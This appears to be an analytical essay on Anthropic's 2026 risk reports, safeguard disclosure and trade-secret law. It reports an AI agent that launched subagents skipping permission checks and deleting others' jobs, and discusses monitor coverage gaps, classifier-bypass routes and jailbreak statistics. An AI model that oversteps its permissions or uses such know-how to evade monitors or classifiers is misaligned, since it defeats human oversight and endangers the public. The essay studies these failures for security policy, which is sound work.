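The public version also omits several useful numbers without marking the omissions, since black bars show only where the company removed text it had written. It doesn't give the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss, how many universal jailbreaks bounty hunters found, or how many days the repairs took. Anthropic says little about the repairs except that it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks it knew about.

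### Eleven months without classifiers

The largest omission in February was of that second kind. Anthropic trains its models partly on feedback from people who talk to a model and rate its answers. Outside vendors supply most of these people. The biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through these human feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026.

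According to The Next Web's account of the August report, about 50,000 people had access to the models and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the low-resource attackers discussed in the February chapter. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have found work with a vendor, where a job as a red-teamer would have been enough to get access.

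A single flag, which Anthropic intended only for internal use, caused the failure by turning off both the blocking and the logging. The system kept no record of conversations that the classifiers would have flagged and sent none of them for review, so the affected channel looked the same to Anthropic as one with no conversations to flag.

Anthropic then had to go back to the raw transcripts. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the contractors had written in the affected period to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless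 or a harmful purpose.

This is decent evidence, but it is weakest on the most important case, a real attacker in a red-teaming job. Such a person would have had an excuse for asking about weapons, and their transcripts would have been among the 378 from which staff read a random sample of 30. Finding no misuse in that sample makes it unlikely that misuse was common among the 378, but doesn't rule out a few cases. Even if 34 of the 378 transcripts were bad, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The review also depends on how well Sonnet 5 picked out the dangerous conversations.

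Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world, partly because the conversations were mostly short and it believes a non-expert would need sustained help. But a person can have many short conversations. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so the platform gave an attacker more than enough opportunity. The better reason to think no harm resulted is that very few people want to build such a weapon, and the review didn't find anyone who did.

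The company nevertheless raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low to low because, it now says, the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Outsiders can't tell how big a change this is. thezvi points out that the terms have no strict definitions, so the correction could mean a doubling of the risk or a much larger increase.

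Anthropic also concluded that finding the gap had made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". An incident described elsewhere in the August report gives some support to this. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key (a code that lets software use a model directly). The key gave them access for about two weeks to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

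Another failure involved an employee rather than contractors. According to a security blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the employee, whose AI use went unlogged, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of other people's jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

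One of these failures came to light through an outsider's tip and the other through the damage it did, rather than through a safeguard working as planned. Anthropic had already conceded in its April report on Mythos Preview that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security showed a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### What a reader could have known in February

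Someone who read the February chapter closely could have learned that the verdict on Opus 4.6 depended on the safeguards, that repairs were slow, that the company had cut back on reviewing logs, and that thousands of people had exemptions. Anthropic volunteered these weaknesses, and a reader could reasonably have decided from them alone that "very low" was too optimistic.

But the reader could not have found the contractor gap even if the report had included the redacted text and the missing section. If Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a possible source of risk, the unredacted report would not have mentioned them either. Publishing it in full in February would have left the public with the same mistaken picture the company had.

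The figures on exemptions made that picture convincing because they looked complete. They covered one large company, one government product and a few hundred other users. Excluding the government's staff, a reader would have counted at most somewhat more than 10,000 people who could use the strongest models without classifiers. There were about five times as many contractors, though they may not all have had access at the same time. Unlike the exempt users, the contractors had not gone through Anthropic's own vetting.

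In a footnote to the February chapter, Anthropic wrote that if the classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, the situation would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare. By then the classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months. Anthropic had estimated that a good public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five, but a malicious contractor would not have needed one on any day during that period.

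None of the checks in the February chapter was well suited to catch this. Bounty hunters attacked a special version of the model through accounts created for that purpose. The threat intelligence contractors looked for leaked keys and for jailbreaks on sale, but people don't need to buy a jailbreak to use a channel that has no classifier. Anthropic sent its test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google clouds. It also periodically inventoried its models across different "surfaces", the products and channels through which people reach them, to see whether the safeguards still applied. The inventory might have found the problem, but only if it had included the feedback platforms.

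Log review might also have found it, since the raw transcripts still existed and Sonnet 5 could search them later. The company had given log review less priority, but that review was meant to find jailbreaks and would have helped here only if the company had thought to look at its contractors' conversations.

thezvi draws a useful lesson for anyone who hears that an attacker has beaten the classifiers. There is a good chance, in thezvi's view, that the attacker went around them and never needed a jailbreak. Most of the effectiveness evidence in the February chapter concerns jailbreaks. It says how many hackers tried, how much they could earn, and how rarely a public jailbreak appeared. All of this bears on how well the classifiers work when they are on.

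A full list of the channels through which anyone could reach the models, stating for each whether the classifiers ran and when somebody last checked, would have been more likely to expose the gap than the missing text. To compile it, employees would have had to ask about each channel. Once it was public, tens of thousands of contractors could have noticed that their platform was missing or that the company claimed a protection they had never encountered, and one of them might have reported it, as an outsider did with the stolen key.

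This is speculative, and there are reasons to doubt it. Most contractors probably never asked a question that the classifiers would have blocked, and a red-teamer who got a dangerous answer might have counted it as a success. The employees who compiled the list might also have made the same mistaken assumption about the flag and written "on" next to the feedback platforms. If they had discovered the mistake, publishing it before fixing it would have shown attackers which job would let them avoid the classifiers.

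Fuller publication in February probably would not have exposed the gap by itself, but preparing a stricter kind of report might have led the company to find it. This is a stronger argument for making developers account for their safeguards' coverage of each channel than for removing redactions.

Once the gap was fixed, Anthropic could publish its duration, its cause, and the number of people and exchanges involved without giving an attacker much to use. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. A competitor that sends its contractors' traffic through an internal channel can act on the disclosure without knowing how Anthropic's classifiers work.

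### The incident missing from the August report

The August report also has redactions, some of which concern how Anthropic monitors models inside the company. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for signs that its models are deceiving users, sabotaging work or weakening security. It published how much traffic these monitors cover. According to ai.rud.is, one covers 25% of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model appears to use tools. People then review about 50 cases a week. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

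Anthropic also disclosed that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but it described them only in the unredacted version. Its unusual reason was to keep the descriptions out of search indexes and training data, where future AI models might learn them. When it asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses of the monitoring, their answers did not include these methods, which is some evidence that withholding the descriptions is worthwhile.

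This is a fairly good example of a redaction that leaves the argument intact. Readers know that the weaknesses exist, that they are simple and that coverage is limited in places, so they can lower their confidence without learning how to switch the monitors off. The redactions in the appendix on the security of the model's weights work less well. The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic attached caveats to six of these controls but redacted the caveats and didn't say which controls they apply to, so readers have to doubt all ten.

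One incident is missing altogether from the part of the report on misalignment. It has no known connection with the contractors. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a review that Anthropic asked Claude to write. The company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and the model spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft assessment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything.

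According to The Next Web, the published review by Mythos 5 began by acknowledging that a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models. The review found the chapter candid and largely faithful to the internal evidence, but made three criticisms. It described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It said the chapter relied on a mechanism that had repeatedly failed to keep certain material out of the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had removed in full an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models. It argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that the company could have published an abstracted account.

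Mythos 5 is one of the models under assessment, and Anthropic both trained it and decided what to publish of its review. Such a model might be expected to go easy on its maker, so its criticisms are more credible than its praise. Its access to internal records that ordinary readers can't see also gives the review weight. But 24 minutes is a short time even for an AI model. Judging an incident informative also doesn't settle whether an account of it would be safe to publish, and Anthropic may have had a reason for withholding it that the review did not consider.

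The contractor gap shows what an abstracted account can look like. Anthropic told the public what had failed, for how long, how many people were affected and how the company searched for harm, but left out the dangerous conversations. For the missing incident, it could have said what kind of behaviour the model showed, whether the monitors caught it, and whether the company had since fixed the cause. Those facts would let readers judge whether the incident fits the verdict of "low". They might also reveal a weakness that the company still can't repair. In that case, it would have been useful, though alarming, for the company to say only that.

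Some outsiders have read material that developers withhold from the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing.

For everyone else, the redacted incident affects how to interpret the failures Anthropic published. thezvi found the report modestly reassuring, provided that the published failures are typical and account for a large share of the serious ones. Anthropic calls them only a "representative sample". If the redacted incident is the worst case, the sample is not representative. Anthropic called the three criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it still left the incident out.

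## What attackers gain from a published description of the safeguards

Anthropic cited public safety for eight of the ten cuts it marked in its February chapter. That reason is good only if an attacker who read the missing text would do better than one who just kept trying things on Claude. Cryptographers and computer security specialists have argued about this kind of secrecy for more than a century. Their answers depend mostly on how quickly attackers could discover the secret themselves and how easily the defender could change it.

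### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

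Kerckhoffs accepted secrets but wanted them to be small and easy to replace. Many people have to know the design of a cipher, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive. A key is short, and its owner can change it quickly. It is also hard to guess, because there are too many possible keys to try and a wrong guess normally gives no hint of the right one.

An AI safeguard has no exact equivalent of a cryptographic key. The nearest candidate is the set of weights inside the classifier, because an attacker who stole them could test requests in private, with no risk of a ban. But attackers don't need the weights. Classifiers make mistakes, and someone who happens on a request that the classifier misjudges will get past it without knowing why. The threshold, the score above which a classifier blocks a conversation, is also a poor substitute for a key. It resembles one in that it is a single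 number the developer can change quickly, but users can estimate it roughly from what gets blocked, and the developer can't change it freely because a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests.

Vetted access comes closer to what Kerckhoffs wanted. An approved customer's login key is short, practically impossible to guess and easy to cancel. Anthropic can therefore say publicly that some users are exempt from its classifiers, and the scheme remains as secure as the vetting and the login keys.

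Secrecy can still be a useful extra layer of protection. Many governments keep the ciphers for their classified messages secret, even though those ciphers may be strong enough to publish. But relying on secrecy is a mistake, because employees leave, documents leak and attackers experiment. A developer that hides its design should still estimate F, the chance that the safeguards fail, as if attackers knew the design. Similarly, Clymer and colleagues want red teams to know at least as much as attackers will.

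### The classifier method that Anthropic published

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For example, it should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes thousands of questions and answers to match the list, other software translates and rephrases them, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. The paper includes the rules for chemical weapons and the procedure for choosing thresholds, but omits "certain details to preserve system security".

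In the test described in "Constitutional Classifiers", Anthropic told its red team how the system was built. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

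Knowing the architecture was evidently not enough to beat this classifier. But the version the attackers faced refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it. Attacks are much easier to block when a classifier can refuse that much than when it must let almost all ordinary traffic through.

Evidence on usable classifiers came a year later, when *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of the system. The paper counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, or about one per 53,000. They found one in 198,000 queries to the newest design, which Anthropic uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and which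 would have refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues described the safeguards in detail. A first stage that uses little compute monitors the main model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score gives the first stage's score a weight of 55% and the second's 45%. They also described two families of attack that had worked on the older design, and the design that replaced it.

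Robustness rose after Anthropic published the basic method. This doesn't prove that publication was harmless, since Anthropic was improving the classifiers the whole time and nobody can observe how they would have fared if the method had stayed secret. The latest robustness figure also depends on a single discovery. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The record shows that a developer can publish its general method and go on using it, provided that it keeps improving it, but shows little about the effect of publishing the details that Anthropic withheld.

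### Swire's model

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to work out when each side is right by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. His model favors disclosure when it mainly helps defenders and secrecy when it mainly helps attackers. Information that helps both a great deal may be suitable for sharing among people who trust one another, and information that helps neither much may as well be public.

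To estimate how much disclosure helps attackers, Swire considers how well a hidden defence stops a first attack, how many times attackers can try, how much they learn, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft on the same problem, illustrates this with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against people who come back or whose friends have told them where it is. The defender can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times.

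Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets a refusal loses only a minute and can ask again. Surprising an attacker with an undisclosed safeguard therefore gives the developer very little protection on the first attempt.

The number of attempts an attacker can make is harder to judge. In *Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) replied to Swire that attackers can run a program as often as they need. Swire answered that they sometimes can't, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access to it. A hosted chatbot fits neither description neatly, because it runs on the developer's computers but anyone with an account can use it all day. The developer can charge for queries, check identities and ban people, which makes attempts more expensive or more difficult, but attackers can still make many of them.

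In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the rate was one serious vulnerability per 198,000 queries. At that rate, an attacker as good as the average tester who sent 100 queries a day would need more than five years to find one. A thousand such attackers who pooled their results would need about two days. The tester who found the single vulnerability took 30 hours, so some people are far better than average.

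Attackers share what they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using only combinations of simple techniques that were already public. A description of the safeguards would have saved an attacker very little work on those two models, but it might help more against the other two.

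What attackers learn from each attempt depends on the feedback they get. They can see whether the system blocked them, but a novice often can't tell whether an answer is correct. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automated grader judged the answers, and the four people who answered all eight questions still took until the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page on the results, points out that a real attacker would have to check an answer by trying to follow it, which is much slower. A developer that published its detailed grading rubrics for dangerous questions would give attackers some of this feedback.

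A chatbot's developer can update its classifiers for every user at once, whereas a company that sells ordinary software has to persuade customers to install a fix. Anthropic chose not to update its classifiers during its jailbreaking challenge. It says that in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update them if it found a weakness. Frequent changes also make old disclosures less useful to attackers, so the developer can publish more about a version it has replaced.

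But a developer can respond only to attacks it notices. Aitel (2004) raised this difficulty when rejecting Swire's comparison between computers and physical places, arguing that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. Anthropic's contractor gap was an extreme case because the flag that switched off the classifiers also switched off their logs.

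In Swire's model, secrecy is more useful for defences that attackers can't see at work. A trespasser who walks past a hidden camera may never find out about it, and so can't learn to avoid it or warn anyone else. In a comment on the security specialist Shostack's blog, Swire conceded that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn, but called surveillance the one clear area where secrecy about methods matters. Real-time classifiers are like pits, because every refusal reveals them. Later log review and the rules for investigating an account are more like cameras. A banned user learns that something gave them away, but usually not what. The case for secrecy is therefore considerably stronger for monitoring than for blocking.

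### Which facts help attackers most

Publishing a fact does harm to the extent that it saves an attacker the work of discovering it. The table below ranks facts about a chatbot's safeguards by how much work they would save an attacker, from least to most. The rankings are judgements based on Swire's factors, not measurements.

| Fact | Can users learn it by probing? | Value to an attacker | What Anthropic has published |
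|---|---|---|---|
| General architecture | Partly | Low | The main design of its 2025 and 2026 classifiers |
| Measured robustness | Roughly, with many attempts | Low | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand test queries |
| Blocked topics | Mostly | Low for a list of topics, moderate for exact rules | The 2025 rules for chemical weapons |
| Thresholds | Roughly | Moderate until the next change | The procedure for choosing them |
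| What triggers an account review | Hardly | High | The existence of log review by slower classifiers |
| Names of exempted organisations | No, though they may come out in other ways | High | Numbers of exempt users, and the existence of Claude Gov |
| A coverage gap that is still open | Only on channels they can reach | Very high | One long gap, after closing it |

Architecture is the least useful detail to an attacker, partly because developers have converged on similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also runs a fast, lightweight filter over all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more compute. Even the 55–45 weighting is of little use to an attacker who can't see either score.

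Publishing measurements of a system's robustness can even deter attackers. Swire's draft contrasts a hidden pit with a high wall, which attackers can see from a distance before deciding whether to attack. A company with weak safeguards risks more by publishing its measurements, because they might direct attackers to its model. However, attackers could identify the weaker models fairly easily anyway by trying the same jailbreaks on each company's model.

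Some robustness figures are also very important for assessing risk. Cunningham and colleagues tested how much two jailbreaks damaged Claude Opus 4's answers. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. They concluded from the difference that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that did less damage. Anthropic published these figures a month before it cut text next to a similar claim in its February report. The missing text may have been more sensitive, but developers can clearly publish useful numbers on this subject.

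How much a published description of blocked topics helps attackers depends on its level of detail. Anyone can learn by asking that Claude won't help with nerve agents. Finding the exact boundary between permitted and forbidden chemistry takes more work, and a published rule would save attackers some of that work. It would also help chemists understand why the system keeps interrupting them. Publishing an old set of rules, as Anthropic did, gives readers a fair idea of the approach without necessarily revealing the current boundary.

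Withholding the names of organisations exempted from the safeguards is easier to justify. An attacker could use the names to decide whose login keys to steal or, with more patience, where to seek a job that provides access. The number of exempt users and a description of the vetting give the public most of what it needs to estimate the risk. Names would also let outsiders judge whether the organisations deserve their exemptions, but a reviewer could check that in private.

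Revealing an open coverage gap can help an attacker far more than describing the safeguards' architecture. The hypothetical attacker from earlier needs 60 answers, which would take 30 days to get from an unguarded model, and getting around the safeguards adds another 45 days. If a description of the architecture saves five of those 45 days, the attacker finishes on day 70 instead of day 75. An attacker who learns of an unguarded channel, and can get into it, finishes on day 30.

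A developer could replace the invented five days with a measurement by giving the description to half of its red team and comparing how long each half takes. Sharma and colleagues described the architecture to their participants generally, so we can't tell from their results how much difference the description made. The comparison would cost little compared with the bounties, and it would provide much better evidence for the argument behind each redaction.

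The evidence about publishing specific weaknesses is better, and it favours secrecy, at least for a time. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that became fully public with attacks on flaws that only a limited group heard about. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. For a chatbot, the closest equivalents are a working jailbreak and an unfixed gap in the safeguards. A general description of a classifier is different because it doesn't reveal where the classifier fails.

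The evidence on software supports delaying disclosure more than withholding it permanently. Once the developer has closed a gap on every channel, an attacker can do little with a description of it. A jailbreak may stay dangerous for longer, because it may still work on other companies' models after one company has blocked it.

Anthropic also considers AI systems possible attackers, and according to ai.rud.is it withheld some weaknesses in its internal monitoring partly to keep them out of models' training data.

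### What defenders gain

Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many separate users to protect, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them all adopt a fix. Much open-source software meets these conditions, but a hosted chatbot mostly doesn't, because one company runs it and can fix it without telling anybody. This weakens the argument that users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves. The defenders who stand to gain from disclosure are outside testers and rival developers.

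Outside testers find problems that a company's own staff miss. During the bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues describe, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had worked, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teams should also attack the surrounding infrastructure.

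Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let them block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But Google says that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A fix also depends on the developer reading the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

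None of these gains required a public description of the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues could brief their testers directly. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Private briefings provide much of the benefit of outside scrutiny without giving attackers any information.

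But the company chooses whom to brief. Anthropic received 800 applications for that bounty programme and invited 405 people. A published method also reaches people who would never apply, including academics who may spot a flaw in the reasoning without querying the system. This is the best security argument for publishing the architecture, and doing so adds little risk because knowing the architecture helps attackers so little. The argument doesn't extend to the names of exempt customers or the triggers for an account review, because outsiders can suggest few improvements to them.

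Rival developers can gain even more than testers, since they may have the same weakness, such as the contractor gap, without knowing it. Private channels are safer for sharing jailbreaks that still work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement that lets members share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it, partly because bounty confidentiality terms leave it unclear whether a tester may warn a second company.

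Security and business interests also diverge over sharing information with rivals. Swire's later work, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes staying secure from winning in the marketplace as motives for secrecy. A developer may have a strong security reason to warn a competitor about a jailbreak that works on both their models, but a commercial reason not to reveal how it fixed its own model.

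## Trade secrets, competitors and liability

Competitors read the same reports as attackers, and they may want to build a similar safeguard, though they rarely want to get past the original. A design that took years of failed attempts to develop can be easy to copy. The facts that help a competitor often differ from those that help an attacker, so a company may have a good security reason for one redaction but only a business reason for another.

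### What a rival could copy

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests without annoying customers is much harder to build than one that blocks everything suspicious, and a rival would want to know how to do it. Anthropic's early test version refused far too much ordinary traffic for a commercial product, while the design it described a year later would have refused almost none. A competitor with the training data, the exact rules and a list of the approaches that failed could skip most of the work between the two versions.

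A full description of the safeguards would also reveal information about the product. Anthropic's newest classifier reads the main model's internal activity, so a detailed description of it would reveal something about how the model works. The size of each classifier and the share of traffic it handles would help a rival estimate what a conversation costs to serve. The names of exempt organisations would show a rival's sales staff which biology customers wanted the service enough to go through vetting.

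xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over a California law on training data, makes the general argument for protecting trade secrets. It argues that companies are unlikely to spend time and money on new products if they can't protect the methods behind them, and that rivals have the skill and motive to use technical details that consumers would ignore.

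This argument may be stronger for safeguards than for training data. A safeguard mainly protects strangers, who don't pay for it, so companies already have too little reason to invest. They can sell only the side benefits, such as fewer false refusals or a reputation that attracts cautious customers. If rivals can copy the design in a few weeks, the company that paid for it has higher costs and no advantage.

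Some of the secrets belong to other firms. In a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, Martinez points out that developers license data and hire evaluators under confidentiality agreements. Developers therefore risk breaching those agreements if they publish too much and breaking a disclosure law if they redact too much.

But companies can't keep this kind of knowledge to themselves for long. Engineers change jobs, and the courts give former employers limited help. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed, for the second time, xAI's claim that OpenAI had encouraged departing xAI employees to steal trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A redaction in a public report may therefore delay a rival less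 than the company hopes.

### Which facts about safeguards are trade secrets

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI's efforts include confidentiality agreements, secure storage, and access that expires when a project no longer needs it.

The definition of a trade secret is broad. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, lists architecture, system prompts, computing power and knowledge of what does not work among the things that could qualify. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability might count. Often only a court settles whether something is a trade secret, so when a company blacks out a passage on this ground, usually nobody has tested the claim.

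The table below applies the two tests to safeguards. The last column is a matter of judgement, because no court has ruled on most of these items.

| Information | Could a rival build or sell something with it? | Trade-secret claim |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights, training data and exact rules | Yes | Strong, unless already published |
| Approaches that failed | Yes, by avoiding them | Strong |
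| Names of exempt customers | Yes, by approaching them | Strong |
| Computing cost of each layer | To some extent | Moderate |
| Topics the classifiers block | A little | Weak, because users can find out by asking |
| Share of test attacks that succeed | Hardly | Weak |
| Time taken to repair a jailbreak | Hardly | Weak |
| Share of users on unguarded channels | Hardly | Weak |

The last three items are close to what an outsider needs to estimate F, the chance that the safeguards fail. A rival could hurt the company by quoting a bad failure rate in its advertising, but it would learn nothing from that rate that it could use to build a better classifier. The conflict between trade secrecy and a public risk estimate is therefore smaller than the broad legal definition suggests.

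The conflict arises again when readers want to check the numbers. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient testing procedure, which any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could then lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers with the failure rate but no way to tell whether the test was any good.

### Forced disclosure and the US Constitution

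The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*, Justice Blackmun (1984) wrote for the Supreme Court that this protection extends to trade secrets. The secrets in that case were health, safety and environmental data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data. In 1978 Congress authorised the agency to publish most data of this kind.

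Whether publication would be a taking depended largely on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning good grounds to invest on the assumption that the data would stay confidential. The Court gave a different answer for each of three periods:

- Before October 1972 the pesticide law was silent about the confidentiality of such data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, and there was a substantial possibility that the government would one day find disclosure to be in the public interest. Publishing this data would not be a taking.
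- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law let companies mark trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. Publishing this data could be a taking.
- After September 1978 companies knew the disclosure rules when they applied for registration. Publishing data within those rules would not be a taking.

Justice O'Connor dissented on the first period because she thought publishing the older data would also be a taking. The case therefore left some doubt about what a company may expect when the law doesn't address disclosure.

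The Court held that the lower court had been wrong to block the law, because a taking is unconstitutional only if the government doesn't pay, and Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. Hattingh overstates the result by writing that the Court struck down part of the law. xAI argues that California has no way to compensate it. If so, a similar state law would be more vulnerable.

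The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of their products and allowed the state to publish them if this "could reduce risks to public health". Although nobody had promised the companies secrecy, Hattingh explains, the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. The lead opinion also doubted that permission to sell cigarettes was a benefit comparable to a pesticide registration. This doubt matters for AI laws because a state may want to defend a disclosure rule as a condition of doing business there.

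### xAI's suit against California

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources and size of the datasets and whether the developer cleaned them. The law has no exemption for trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries, while xAI sued over the law in December 2025 and posted a limited disclosure the next day.

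AB 2013 covers training data, and filtering that data can be a safeguard. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, which supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best protection against chemical and biological misuse. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses something about the data. A high-level summary might show that filtering took place, though perhaps not how well it worked.

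xAI argued first that forced publication amounts to seizing its property, since a trade secret stops existing once everyone knows it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won that argument about a trade secret. xAI's second argument is more conventional and asks the court to weigh three factors: the economic damage to the company, the public purpose of the rule and the company's reasonable expectations. Hattingh doubts that xAI could have expected secrecy for summaries of this sort, because the industry is new and rules were likely to follow.

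In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

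The judge left open the possibility that such information could be secret. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, note the court's statement that, "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". A developer might have a stronger case if it identified a particular method and showed that the law would require it to disclose that method. The same would presumably apply to a safeguard. "Our defences are proprietary" would be too vague, but a claim about one unpublished way of training a classifier might succeed.

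xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the duty to disclose remains in force. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company still hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would not finally settle the constitutional questions.

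xAI also claims that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to describe its products. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that this claim would succeed, though not a likelihood. Supporters of the law warn in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* that such a victory would become a roadmap for attacking every state AI transparency law, including California's SB 53. Hattingh considers SB 53 relatively safe from takings claims, partly because it lets companies redact trade secrets. That exemption would be much less help against a claim about compelled speech.

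### Whether exemptions harden into rights

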